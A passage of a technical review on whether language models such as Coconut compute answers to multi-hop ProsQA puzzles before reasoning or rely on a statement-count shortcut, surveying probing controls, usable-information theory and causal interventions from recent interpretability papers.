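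The direct model is the most relevant to early answers because it answers from the question without any reasoning steps. Its results show that a high score on ordinary puzzles can depend heavily on a count, but the model could still be combining the count with some real inference and answering wrongly when the two conflict.

### Do the puzzles contain usable cues?

Cheng and Zhang seem to contradict themselves about whether their puzzles allow shortcuts. When they introduce ProsQA-Ext, they write that no superficial features reveal the answer, so guessing from such features would be right about half the time. Later they write that the graphs inherit uneven statement counts from ProsQA and that these counts allow shortcuts.

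Cheng and Zhang's appendix helps to resolve this. In every puzzle, they assign the names after building the graph, shuffle the statements and balance the order of the two candidates, so names, statement order and answer position give no clue to the answer. But the count is still informative in the shorter puzzles, because the graphs resemble ProsQA's. Cheng and Zhang sampled the training graphs to match ProsQA in size, path length and other properties, and they reused its published graphs for the short test puzzles.

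A separate algorithm builds the puzzles of seven to twelve hops. It makes two paths of equal length, one ending in each candidate, and any further statement leads to an entity on neither path, so exactly one statement leads to each candidate. The claim that there are no usable cues is therefore correct for the candidates in these long puzzles. The later remark about shortcuts is correct for the short puzzles, including those used for training.

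This could explain why the direct and pause-token models did poorly on long puzzles, since the count they had learned to use was no longer available. It doesn't explain why the chain-of-thought model failed. In the long puzzles, entities on the correct path still have only one statement leading to them, while entities off the path have extra ones, so the cue this model uses for its first step should still tend to favor the correct path. It more likely failed because it had to write longer chains than any in its training data.

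### The search in the bottleneck model

Cheng and Zhang compared the models' hidden states with the sets of entities that a search would reach after each hop. For Mira, these sets are {sorn, tavin} after one hop, {plim, brole, lurr} after two, and {keth} after three. They checked whether puzzles with similar sets at a given depth also had similar hidden states at a given position. In the latent models, sets from later hops matched the hidden states at later thoughts, most consistently in the bottleneck model. The direct and pause-token models showed almost no such progression.

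This comparison used only last-layer states, so it would have missed a search the direct model carried out across its four layers. The evidence that the direct model guesses comes from the matched pairs.

The researchers next tested whether the latent thoughts cause the answer. They swapped the endings of two statements in a puzzle, one on the correct path and one on the rival path. In Mira's puzzle, "Every brole is a keth" and "Every neff is a vost" could become "Every brole is a vost" and "Every neff is a keth". The swap makes Mira a vost, but every entity still appears in as many statements, so a model that only counts appearances would give the same answer as before.

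The researchers ran the model on the original and altered puzzles, then copied one latent thought from the altered run into the original run. They recomputed the later thoughts and checked whether the answer changed to that of the altered puzzle. In the bottleneck model, copying an early thought could change the answer when the exchange was near the start entity, but only later thoughts had this effect when the exchange was further along the path. A search moving outwards from the start would produce this pattern. It was less clear in the full-latent model and absent in the pause-token model.

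Six thoughts are enough for puzzles of up to twelve hops, and the bottleneck model was about as accurate with five or seven thoughts as with six, so the search does not take exactly one hop per thought.

Cheng and Zhang also looked for the parts of the network that do this. The bottleneck model has 20 components that could contribute to each new thought (16 attention heads and four feed-forward blocks). They replaced components one at a time with their average output, continuing as long as the remaining ones still chose the same candidate as the full model at least 90 per cent of the time and closely reproduced its margin between the two candidates. This left eight components. On other puzzles of seven to twelve hops, these eight matched the full model 90.9 per cent of the time. Agreement was 52.7 per cent when they removed those eight and 55.8 per cent when they kept a random eight.

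The pruned circuit also responded to transplants. On eight-hop puzzles with an exchange at the fourth hop, transplanting a thought raised the share of altered answers by up to 63.9 percentage points, compared with 69.9 in the full model. Further interventions suggest that it works like this:

1. The current thought represents the entities that the search has reached.
2. One attention head in the top layer finds statements that begin with those entities and retrieves the entities at the other end.
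3. The top layer's feed-forward block, together with the existing contents of the hidden state, carries the result into the next thought.
4. Three heads in the same layer compare the current state with the two candidates and pass on evidence for the one that matches.

The loop resembles the construction that Zhu and colleagues specified by hand, but here training produced it from answers alone. This is good evidence that a small model can learn to follow the statements even when a count would usually be enough. However, the search runs across latent thoughts, not within the question. Cheng and Zhang did not test a pretrained twelve-layer GPT-2, so it is still unclear whether fine-tuned Coconut's early answer comes from a count.

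### When training favours counting

*Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (Ye, Fu and colleagues, 2025) presents a theory of when a network learns to count. The network receives a whole graph as a matrix and must decide which pairs of nodes are connected. The paper proves that a simplified transformer with $L$ layers can solve every graph in which connected nodes are at most $3^L$ steps apart. Each layer combines three copies of the previous layer's result, so the range triples with each layer, from three steps to nine to 27.

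What the network learns depends on the training graphs. If most are within this range, training strengthens the part of the network that follows connections. If many are beyond it, training strengthens a rule based on how many connections each node has, because the network can't solve those graphs properly and the rule still helps.

An experiment with standard two-layer transformers shows that a high score can be misleading. After training on random 20-node graphs, the models solved new graphs of the same kind almost perfectly. They failed on nearly all graphs made of two separate ten-node chains, even though connected nodes in those graphs are at most nine steps apart. Both simplified and standard transformers learned the general method when training excluded graphs beyond the network's range.

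By this formula, a four-layer network has a range of 81 steps, so Cheng and Zhang's direct model should have handled six hops easily, but it counted anyway. The formula probably doesn't apply to language models, because they have to extract the graph from statements in random order and can only use earlier text at each position. Still, a network is more likely to learn to count when the puzzles need more steps than its layers can handle. GPT-2 has three times as many layers as the direct model, which makes it more plausible that its early answer is computed, but doesn't prove it.

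### Hops within one forward pass

Other researchers have looked for intermediate entities inside a forward pass, mostly with questions about facts that a model learned in training. In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Here the intermediate answer, or bridge entity, is John Lennon, and the target is Yoko Ono. To exclude guesses, they removed questions that the model could still answer when part of the question was missing, such as "Imagine" or "the performer of".

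They read the hidden states with Patchscopes, a method that copies a hidden state into a second prompt and has the model continue the text. The second prompt contains short descriptions of well-known entities, so the model tends to name and describe whatever entity the copied state represents. In LLaMA 2 13B, which has 40 layers, they could read the bridge entity at the word "Imagine" in 49 per cent of the correctly answered questions, from layer 7.7 on average. They could read the target at the last token in 71 per cent of these questions, from layer 16.9 on average.

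Biran and colleagues concluded that the model completes the first hop in its early layers and the second hop later. They suspected that some failures happen because the first hop finishes too late, when the remaining layers no longer have access to the second fact. So they copied hidden states from later layers back into earlier ones and let the model continue. This corrected 32 to 66 per cent of the failures, depending on the model and the token. These figures are a best case, because a failure counted as corrected if any combination of layers gave the right answer.

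Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) extended this to four hops in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*. They trained GPT-2-style models from random weights on invented facts such as "Jennifer's instructor is Robert", then asked questions such as who the teacher of Jennifer's instructor is. The test questions combined facts in ways the models had not seen in training.

The models learned to answer in a single forward pass, but they needed much more training data as the number of hops grew. With 500 people and 20 relations, 20,000 questions were enough for two hops, while three hops took about 200,000 and four hops about two million. When Yao and colleagues trained the models on shorter questions first, 100,000 four-hop questions were enough.

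They then trained linear probes to find each entity along the chain in the four-hop model. The probes consistently found all of them only at the last token before the answer. To test whether the model used these entities, the researchers replaced that token's hidden state, one layer at a time, with one from a question that differed in a single entity. Changing the first entity had its largest effect in the first layer, the second mattered mainly in layers two and three, and the later entities mattered in deeper layers. This is strong evidence that a single forward pass can carry out several hops in order.

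Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on depth, for models whose attention pattern does not depend on the start entity. For some sets of relations, a model that handles $k$ hops needs

$$L \ge \frac{k}{8pdH}$$

layers, where $p$ is the number of bits per value, $d$ the length of the hidden state and $H$ the number of attention heads. The required depth therefore grows in proportion to the number of hops if everything else stays fixed. But the bound is very loose. For GPT-2's 768 numbers and 12 heads, with 16 bits per value, the denominator is about 1.2 million, so the theorem doesn't rule out a single layer for four hops. The experiments are better evidence that models use their depth this way.

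ProsQA has fewer than 18,000 training puzzles, but that may be enough for a model to learn hops of this kind. Yao and colleagues found that the need for data comes mainly from the number of possible combinations of relations. When they allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, the model learned four-hop questions from the same amount of data as two-hop ones. ProsQA has just one relation, "is a", and it states the facts in the question, so the model doesn't have to memorise them.

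Coconut's staged training might also help, because each stage requires the model to do slightly more without words. Yao and colleagues similarly trained their models on shorter questions before longer ones, and this schedule built up the lookups gradually, with the first hop forming in the lower layers and later hops above it. Coconut could have acquired a real multi-hop computation within the question in the same way, although this is only an analogy.

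### When the answer appears before the steps

*Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) casts doubt on whether models always work in this order, and therefore on whether finding brole in a lower layer and keth in a higher one is a reliable sign of inference. The paper applied Patchscopes to questions of two to four hops about real-world facts. In four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer became readable at the last token from layer 4.2 on average, while the first bridge entity became readable at the start entity only from layer 5.6.

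Among individual questions in which both entities were readable, the answer came before the first bridge entity in 37.2 per cent of two-hop questions, 46.0 per cent of three-hop questions and 69.8 per cent of four-hop questions. The trend is clear, but the result is less general than the paper's title suggests. On average, the first bridge entity still came before the answer in Llama on two- and three-hop questions, and in GPT-J, the other model, on questions of every length.

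Liu and colleagues propose that early layers recall many related facts at once, sometimes including the answer, and that attention in later layers selects what the question needs. They compare this early recall to intuition. But disrupting the last few tokens in the early layers affected GPT-J strongly and Llama much less. The early answer therefore seems to have mattered least in Llama, where the order was most clearly reversed.

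Some early readings may also be accidental. Patchscopes can produce common names, such as countries, from early layers that contain little information, and a study that records the first success at any layer will count these as successes. Liu and colleagues filtered out such cases and still found the reversal. But unlike Biran and colleagues, they did not exclude questions that a model could answer with part of the text missing, so some of the early answers could be guesses at a common answer.

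Biran and colleagues had already found a hint of this. At the last token of LLaMA 2 13B, the target became readable at layer 16.9 on average, before the bridge entity at 18.2. The bridge entity came first, as expected, only when they read it at its own, earlier position in the question.

The stages can also overlap. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) applied the logit lens to a model trained with a recurrent architecture and found that the second hop began at layer 6, where the second relation's probability started to fall and the answer's started to rise. *When do stored facts become available in looped transformers?* (2026) studied models that run the same layers repeatedly and reported that information about the next entity develops while information about the current one persists. So even in a model that works hop by hop, brole need not disappear when keth emerges.

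In ProsQA, an early answer can't be a remembered fact because the names are invented. But a count could still make keth readable in a low layer, before brole, so a researcher who finds keth first needs other evidence to tell whether the model guessed.

### Collecting facts in parallel

Tang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?*, found that models use a method that is neither a simple guess nor a step-by-step calculation. They gave models short texts in which someone puts objects into numbered boxes, removes them or moves them between boxes. Each text ends with a phrase for the model to complete, such as "Box 1 contains the".

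A person would probably update a mental picture of all the boxes while reading. If a model did this, its hidden state at the last token should show where every object is. Tang and colleagues trained linear probes to read these locations from CodeLlama-13B. Accuracy stayed below 30 per cent for objects mentioned in the text, compared with about 12 per cent by chance. Probes that only classified whether an object was in the box in question reached nearly 90 per cent, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

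Once the question specifies a box, the model seems to collect the relevant statements in parallel rather than work through the changes to that box in successive layers. If it did the latter, the box's earlier contents should have been readable in lower layers than its final contents, but the researchers found no such order.

This method can also rely on a shortcut, in which the model marks an object as removed when the text says to remove it, without properly connecting the removal to a particular box. The shortcut works in the usual puzzles because each object appears only once. Tang and colleagues therefore wrote texts in which it would fail, such as one that says to remove the hat from Box 0 when the hat is in Box 3. CodeLlama-13B wrongly left the hat out of Box 3 in 84 per cent of cases, and Llama-3.1-70B did so in 49 per cent. Erasing the mark in a single layer restored the object in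 66 and 59 per cent of these failures, respectively.

Parallel collection alone can't solve Mira's puzzle. The statements about Box 1 all mention Box 1 or an object that the text places there, but "Every brole is a keth" mentions neither Mira nor tavin. A model that collected only the statements about Mira would find only tavin and sorn. It would need at least one more stage to connect the statements. But it could link tavin to keth through brole before connecting Mira to them, and then the entities would not become readable in the order of the hops.

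### Telling the two explanations apart

A good test would therefore combine both approaches: changing the puzzles and reading the layers. A researcher would take the fine-tuned Coconut model, stop it at the end of the question and compare keth with vost after each of the 12 layers. The puzzles would come in several versions, some with the usual cue, some with equal counts for both candidates, and some with the cue reversed. Others would exchange the endings of two statements, as Cheng and Zhang did, so that the answer changes but the counts do not. The two explanations predict different results:

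| Test | If the model counts statements | If the model follows the hops |
|---|---|---|
| Equal counts | keth and vost score about the same | keth leads |
| Reversed counts | vost leads | keth leads |
| Exchanged endings, same counts | the preference stays with keth | the preference moves to vost |
| Intermediate entities in lower layers | tavin and brole don't stand out | tavin and brole stand out somewhere in the question |

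The first three rows are the most informative because they don't depend on the order in which entities become readable. If keth still led in most puzzles with reversed counts, but in fewer than usual, the model would probably be using both the count and the statements.

For the last row, the researcher should read the model's activations at the entities' mentions throughout the question as well as at its end, because the model may connect some of the statements before it reaches the last token. The researcher should also train any probe on puzzles with equal counts, so that the probe doesn't learn the cue itself.

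Reversing the cue also makes the puzzles less like those in the model's training data, so unfamiliarity could cause some errors. A researcher can check for this by redirecting the same number of statements to an entity that is not a candidate. If the model stays accurate on those puzzles but prefers vost when the statements lead to keth, its early answer depends on the count.

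## What linear and nonlinear probes can rule out

Trained probes can find answers that the logit lens misses. But a trained probe could find the answer keth in the hidden states either because the model had computed it or because the probe had learned to compute it from the puzzle information in those states. The experiment therefore needs controls to show that the model computed the answer.

### The question already determines the answer

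Mira's ten statements and the final sentence allow only one answer. Anything that preserves the whole question, including the plain text, therefore contains the answer too. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) points out that a sufficiently expressive probe with enough training data can learn any task from a lossless encoding. The GPT-2 model that Hao and colleagues trained to answer ProsQA immediately is in effect such a probe. It reads only the words of a puzzle and solved about three quarters of the test set.

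Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, make the argument exact using mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another. It takes one bit to specify which of ProsQA's two candidates is correct, and the question contains that bit. Passing the question through a network can't add information about the answer, and it loses none if different questions produce different hidden states. Pimentel and colleagues prove this for BERT, an older language model, ignoring the limited precision of computer arithmetic. The same reasoning applies to GPT-2, and even to a network with random weights.

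They conclude that anyone who wants to measure information should use the best probe available, because a weaker one underestimates it. But they concede that a perfect probe would reveal nothing about the model, only about the task, so they recommend studying how easily a probe can extract the information. Ease of extraction is hard to define. The number of layers in a probe doesn't measure it, since a single hidden layer can represent any function if it is wide enough.

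The risk also grows with how much of the question a probe can read. Attention probes, which researchers have trained on the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, combine hidden states from many positions. They therefore have more information to solve a puzzle with than a probe that reads one vector.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, define information relative to what an observer can compute. They start with a set of allowed predictors $\mathcal{V}$, such as all linear probes. Each predictor $f$ receives an input $x$, or no input (written $\varnothing$), and returns a probability for every possible answer $y$. The usable information is the amount by which the input improves the best allowed prediction:

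$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X), \qquad H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\big[-\log_2 f[x](y)\big]$$

The second expression is the lowest average cross-entropy loss, measured here in bits, that any predictor in $\mathcal{V}$ can reach. If $\mathcal{V}$ contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information. If $\mathcal{V}$ is smaller, computation can increase usable information. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which contains all the information in the original but is useless to a reader who can't break the code. Decrypting the message creates usable information. A forward pass can also create it in Mira's puzzle, by turning ten separate statements into a vector from which a linear probe can read keth.

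To apply the definition to ProsQA, let $Y$ be the correct candidate, and let the allowed probes score each candidate $e$ by

$$s(e) = w_e \cdot M h$$

where $h$ is the hidden state at the marker after the question, $w_e$ is the candidate's row in the output matrix, and $M$ is a matrix that the probe learns. A softmax over the two scores gives the probabilities. This is a linear probe, and if $M$ leaves $h$ unchanged, it is the logit lens.

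Without input, the best prediction is 50 per cent for each candidate, which gives a loss of one bit. Suppose that the best linear probe always gives its choice a probability of 0.9 and is right in 90 per cent of puzzles. Its average loss is $-0.9\log_2 0.9 - 0.1\log_2 0.1 \approx 0.47$ bits, so the hidden state has 0.53 bits of information about the answer that a linear probe can use.

Some of the information a probe finds in the hidden state could come from the number of statements. If a probe that sees only the counts is right in 70 per cent of puzzles, with matching confidence, the counts provide 0.12 bits of usable information. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a conditional version of this measure, which covers only what a probe can use beyond a second variable. A probe given both the counts and the hidden state would gain at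 least 0.41 bits over one given only the counts, and a linear probe could not have got those bits from the counts.

A number of this kind means little unless the researcher also names the set of probes. The number is harder to estimate for larger sets, because the error bound that Xu and colleagues prove grows with the set's complexity and shrinks with more examples. A set of linear probes can also be large. For GPT-2, $M$ has 768 × 768 = 589,824 weights, while ProsQA has 17,886 training puzzles.

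### What the controls exclude

Hewitt and Liang's control task tests for memorisation by the probe. They give each word in the vocabulary a fixed random label and train the same kind of probe to predict it. A language model can't have learned these labels, so the probe has to memorise them. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. Using hidden states from ELMo, an older language model, a linear probe identified parts of speech with 97.2 per cent accuracy and scored 71.2 on the control, for a selectivity of 26.0. A nonlinear probe scored 97.3 on parts of speech and 92.8 on the control, for a selectivity of 4.5. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity to 16.6 and barely changed its accuracy.

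*Refit the Probe* (2026) gives an example of a clean result on a bracket-matching task. Probes trained on the real labels were always right, while probes trained on shuffled labels stayed at about 24 per cent, the score achievable from position alone.

Shuffling labels across all puzzles would not catch a probe that counts statements, though. The shuffle also destroys the link between the count and the answer, so the control probe fails and the real one appears selective. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) deals with a similar problem, in which a probe could predict success just by recognising a hidden state's position. Its control shuffles labels only among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate. All 50 real probes still did better than their controls. For ProsQA, a researcher could shuffle the answers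 only among puzzles whose candidates have the same statement counts. The control probe could then still use the count, so any advantage of the real probe would have to come from something else.

Accuracy on a control task depends on the hidden states as well as the probe, because the hidden states affect how easily the probe can memorise labels. When *Probing via Prompting* (2022) replaced a trained model with a random one, accuracy on the control task dropped substantially.

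A probe on the input embeddings shows how much the words reveal before any layer has processed them. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) includes a version that uses only which tokens occur in the prompt and how often. For Mira's puzzle, adding up all the input vectors would give nearly the same information. Including the question, vost occurs three times and keth twice, so the sum resembles vost's vector more than keth's. This baseline can be hard to beat. Pimentel and colleagues found that BERT's hidden states gave more information about parts of speech than ordinary word vectors did in only five of eleven languages.

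Even untrained layers mix information from different words, which a probe can exploit. Hewitt and Liang passed ELMo's word vectors through an untrained network and could still identify parts of speech with 96.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 97.2 and 96.6 for ELMo's two trained layers. The gap was wider for grammatical links between words, at 79.9 per cent against 89.7 and 84.5. A study of Coconut should include a second baseline, GPT-2 with its usual pretraining but no training on ProsQA's puzzles, to show what that training added.

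The last control is to test the probe on material unlike its training data. A researcher can reserve some invented names for testing, since a probe can't have memorised anything about names it has never seen. Near-copies of a puzzle must also stay together, either all in the training set or all in the test set. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) kept all variants of a question together, although dropping this rule changed its results by at most two percentage points.

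Graph shapes absent from the probe's training data are a harder test. If a probe trained on puzzles of three and four hops also works on puzzles of five and six, it probably hasn't learned to follow paths itself, because it wasn't trained on the extra hops. If it fails, the result is ambiguous, because the model may have no early answer for the longer puzzles.

### When both probes succeed

If a linear and a nonlinear probe both find the target at the end of the question, and both clearly beat these controls, the model has an early answer in a form that a linear probe can read. A linear probe can do little to connect separate statements, so the forward pass must have done most of the connecting. Later layers begin by taking weighted sums of the hidden state, so they could easily pick up such an answer, but whether they do needs a separate test. The model could still have got the answer by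 counting.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, show that even a perfect probe score can mislead. They gave 250 questions from each of three datasets to Qwen3-14B, with the datasets chosen to represent deductive, inductive and abductive reasoning (inferring the best explanation). A linear probe on layer 32 identified the type of reasoning with 100 per cent accuracy, which a test with randomly permuted labels confirmed was far above chance. But each type came from a single dataset, so the probe could have recognised the dataset by its vocabulary or layout.

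The researchers then removed from the hidden states everything linearly predictable from the dataset's identity, the number of answer options and the length of the response. The probe's accuracy fell to about 33.5 per cent, where chance is 33.3. This result doesn't justify their conclusion that the separation came entirely from format. The dataset labels match the reasoning-type labels exactly, so accuracy would have fallen to chance even if the model did represent types of reasoning. The experiment does show that the original accuracy of 100 per cent was no evidence for such a representation.

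The count is easier to control for in ProsQA, because researchers can reverse it, as Cheng and Zhang did, instead of trying to subtract it from the hidden states afterwards.

A probe might also detect the answer the model is about to give rather than the correct one. Liang and Pan trained their probes only on problems that the model solved, where the two answers are identical. Testing the fine-tuned Coconut on ordinary puzzles has nearly the same limitation, since it got only three of 300 wrong. Distinguishing the two answers would require puzzles that the model often fails, such as ones with the count reversed if the model relies on the count.

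### When only the nonlinear probe succeeds

In this case, the model may hold the answer in a complicated form, or it may hold only the parts and the probe combines them. For example, the hidden state could contain "tavin leads to brole" and "brole leads to keth" separately, and the probe could infer that tavin leads to keth.

Before choosing between these explanations, it is worth checking what failed. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B additions of three-digit numbers and tried to read the first digit of the sum from the hidden state at the equals sign. Their "linear probe" calculated one weighted sum and rounded it to the nearest digit. It performed poorly at every layer. A nonlinear probe reached about 92 per cent in the last layers, and so did a circular probe, which calculates two weighted sums and converts the angle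 between them into a digit:

$$\theta = \text{atan2}(w_1 \cdot h,\; w_2 \cdot h), \qquad \hat{y} = \frac{10\,\theta}{2\pi}$$

The model appears to arrange the digits in a circle, with 9 next to 0. The first probe failed because it used a single weighted sum, which can only place the digits along a line. A third probe, which computes a separate weighted sum for each of the ten digits and picks the highest, did as well as the circular one. This probe is also linear in the sense used here, so the digit was linearly readable despite the first probe's failure.

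The same mistake is easy to make with ProsQA. If the model represents its answer as "keth", a linear probe that has to output "first candidate" or "second candidate" would probably fail, because it would also need to match the name to its place in the question. Scoring each candidate with its own row, as in the formula above, avoids this problem.

Sun and colleagues also tested whether their probes were doing the addition themselves. The probes read the digits of the two original numbers at layer 5 with accuracies between 88 and 100 per cent, but read the correct sum reliably only in much later layers. A probe that could add should have found the sum as soon as the digits were available. A similar test for Mira's puzzle would check whether a nonlinear probe can read "Every brole is a keth" in early layers but finds the target only in later ones. If so, the probe probably isn't solving the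 puzzle itself, though later layers might just arrange the statements so that a probe can combine them more easily.

The evidence in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) is less clear. They used hidden states from before generation to predict whether GPT-OSS-20B would solve a problem, with reasoning effort set to low, medium or high. One set of probes predicted whether the majority of five answers would be correct. These probes were scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing scores 0.5. Another set, on different mathematics problems, predicted the share of attempts that would succeed and was scored by rank correlation, where guessing scores zero.

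| Reasoning effort | Majority vote: linear | Majority vote: nonlinear | Success rate: linear | Success rate: nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.44 |
| Medium | 0.70 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
| High | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.11 |

Lugoloobi and colleagues infer from the majority-vote results that the signal remains at high effort but becomes less linear. The success-rate results are evidence against this, since the nonlinear probe's score falls to just 0.11. A wide enough nonlinear probe can reproduce any linear one, so with unlimited data it should never do worse. The low score therefore probably reflects a training problem, and a gain of 0.12 in one setting is not enough to establish a nonlinear signal. These probes also predict success rather than the answer, and a model could represent a problem as easy without having solved it.

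### When neither probe succeeds

If both the linear and nonlinear probes fail, this rules out an early answer only in the forms they can detect, at the positions tested. The answer might be at another token, or the probes might have had too few training examples. A researcher can test for the second problem by training the same probes on something the hidden state should contain, such as the start entity. If the probes can identify Mira but can't distinguish keth from vost, their failure is much more informative. Adding capacity to a probe doesn't necessarily help. In one group of small transformers in *Refit the Probe*, a linear probe scored 0.560 and a nonlinear one scored 0.525.

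Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, compared several methods of reading a model's answer from its hidden states. The tests covered 12 simple word tasks, such as naming a country's capital, in six models of seven to nine billion parameters. The logit lens could read the answer in 61 of the 72 combinations of task and model. A tuned lens, which learns to rescale and shift the hidden state before applying the output layer, could read it in one more, and a nonlinear probe in another five. None of the methods tested could read it in the remaining five.

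Without a control task, three of those five would have looked like successes. In the task of naming an object's colour, the nonlinear probe had the right colour among its ten best guesses in 82 to 88 per cent of cases, but so did probes trained on random labels, since ten guesses cover most of the common colours.

In all five combinations, Nadaf could still get correct answers by adding a vector derived from task examples to the model's hidden states. This doesn't prove that the probes had missed an answer, because such vectors worked best in early layers and the model may have computed the answer only afterwards.

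### When a trained probe succeeds where the logit lens fails

A hidden state can contain the answer in a form that the output layer does not decode. Nadaf's clearest example is a task that asks for a word's first letter. In the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, the logit lens had the correct letter among its top ten predictions in at most 8.1 per cent of cases, and the tuned lens did no better. The nonlinear probe reached 91.2 per cent at layer 38 of 42, compared with 34.6 per cent for its control. Nadaf did not train an ordinary linear probe, so the letter may have been linearly readable in a direction that the output layer does not use.

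For the fine-tuned Coconut, the logit lens already finds the target at step 0, so a trained probe could add only detail. A probe would be more useful on the model that writes out its steps, which might already represent keth just before it writes "tavin". Rizvi-Martel and colleagues leave further probing of the models' internal reasoning to future work.

Suppose a linear probe, tested on puzzles with equal counts, could distinguish keth from vost in the written-chain model at step 0 and performed well above the untrained baseline. Both models would then have an early answer, and their belief curves would differ mostly because training required them to output different things. If the probe failed on the written-chain model but succeeded on Coconut with the same amount of data, the difference between the curves would be much stronger evidence that only Coconut has the answer before it starts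 reasoning.

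## Whether the model uses the answer a probe can read

If a probe reads keth at the end of the question, the hidden state contains the answer, but the model's output may not depend on it. Testing whether it does requires a causal intervention, which means changing a hidden state or an input and observing whether the answer changes.

### How a readable answer can have no effect

A probe can read an answer that the model doesn't use, because the probe has its own weights, while the hidden state affects the output only through the model's later weights. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) gives a small example, adapted here to two candidates, keth and vost. Let $Z$ be 1 if keth is correct and 0 if vost is, and suppose that the hidden state contains only this number. The output layer gives vost a score of 0 and keth a score of $Z - 2$, which is either −1 or −2.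 The model therefore always answers vost, even when keth is correct, while a probe on the same hidden state is right every time.

*Learning to Read Out* found that early in the training of the language model Pythia-6.9B, a probe could detect whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural before the model's output reflected it.

An answer can also appear too late in the network for the model to use it. In a standard transformer, later positions attend to what the lower layers computed at earlier positions, not to the top layer's result. If keth becomes readable at a word of the question only after the top layer, it can influence only the prediction of the next word, which is already given in the question. Coconut's latent positions are an exception, because the model feeds the top-layer hidden state back in as input.

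Researchers use three main interventions to test whether a readable entity matters. They can swap the entity's direction for another's, copy a whole hidden state from a matched puzzle, or remove the latent thoughts. A swap changes the hidden state $h$ to

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d_o)\,d_o + s\,|h \cdot d_o|\,d_n$$

where $d_o$ and $d_n$ are vectors of length one for the old and new entities, and $s$ sets the strength. If the state contains 3 units of keth and $s$ is 2, the swap removes those 3 units and adds 6 units of vost. This is specific, but it fails if the chosen direction isn't the one that later layers read. Copying the whole state avoids that problem but also brings in everything else the state contains.

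### An entity readable at two positions and used at one

*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) applied both edits to Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer model. The prompts were two-hop questions such as "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model has to get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, without writing "Texas". The researchers used only the questions it answered correctly, which were 25 of 46 about American cities and 30 of 51 about cities elsewhere.

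The hidden states were read with the logit lens and a Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change at a given layer would affect the final output, averaged over many texts. At the city's name, the Jacobian lens ranked the state among its top five words from a median of layer 7 on for American cities, while the logit lens did so only from layer 22. At the last token of the prompt, the Jacobian lens found the state from layer 23 and the capital from layer 27. A wrong state from another question never reached the top five at the city's name.

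The researchers then replaced the state or country with another one, using the Jacobian lens's directions. These are the shares of pairs in which the model gave the new capital:

| Edit | American cities | Other cities |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the state or country at the city's name | 92% | 98% |
| Same swap with the logit lens's directions | 38% | 25% |
| Swap the city itself at its name | 65% | 85% |
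| Swap the state or country at the last token | at most 8% | at most 22% |

Random edits never succeeded. Swapping the state worked better than swapping the city, so by the middle layers the model seems to read the state at that position, not just the city's name.

Copying whole hidden states from a question about another city showed at which layer the information moves to the last token. Up to layer 24, copying changed the answer only at the city's name, and from layer 25 only at the last token. A probe can therefore read Texas at the last token before the hidden state there affects the answer.

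From layer 25 onward, the evidence that the model doesn't use Texas at the last token is weaker. Copying the whole hidden state there changes the answer, but the copied state may also contain the new capital, so only the failed swap suggests that Texas has no role. A swap can also fail because the lens has the wrong direction for a word the model does use. This happened in the same study on antonym and translation questions, where swaps succeeded at most 7 per cent of the time, although copying the word's whole hidden state succeeded in 80 to 88 per cent of cases.

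Edits that swapped the country changed the answer in 98 per cent of pairs, which a purely memorised link from city to capital would not explain. From the probe readings alone, the model had seemed to have memorised the capital for each city, because for cities outside America the capital usually became readable at the last token no later than the country.

### Copied, mixed and computed values

*Copied, Mixed or Computed?* (Merin, 2026) found the same split between positions in another model, Qwen2.5-7B, with stronger evidence about the last token. At that token, a simple readout identified the country with 92 to 100 per cent accuracy from layer 12, but replacing the entire hidden state had no effect through layer 20. At the city's name, replacing only the 24 dimensions that represented the country made the model give the other country's capital in 79 per cent of 1,038 pairs. Replacing the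 whole state did so in 85 per cent, and replacing a random set of dimensions had essentially no effect.

Merin is mainly concerned that the information a probe reads may be copied from the input rather than computed. The study used 137 sets of ten arithmetic questions. Within each set, the questions differed only in the last digit of one number. After each set's average hidden state was subtracted, a probe at the last token of the prompt read that digit with an average accuracy of 79 to 88 per cent in three models and 92 to 97 per cent in a fourth. Guessing would give 10 per cent. An ordinary probe, which is given one question at a time, scored between 12 and 27 per cent, and never more than 52 per cent even with 45,000 training questions.

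A failed probe is therefore weak evidence that a value is absent. A successful probe is also ambiguous, because even an irrelevant number or a colour word left information that a probe could read at the same position. If the state contains copies of $a$ and $b$, a probe may predict something about $a+b$ even if the model never added them.

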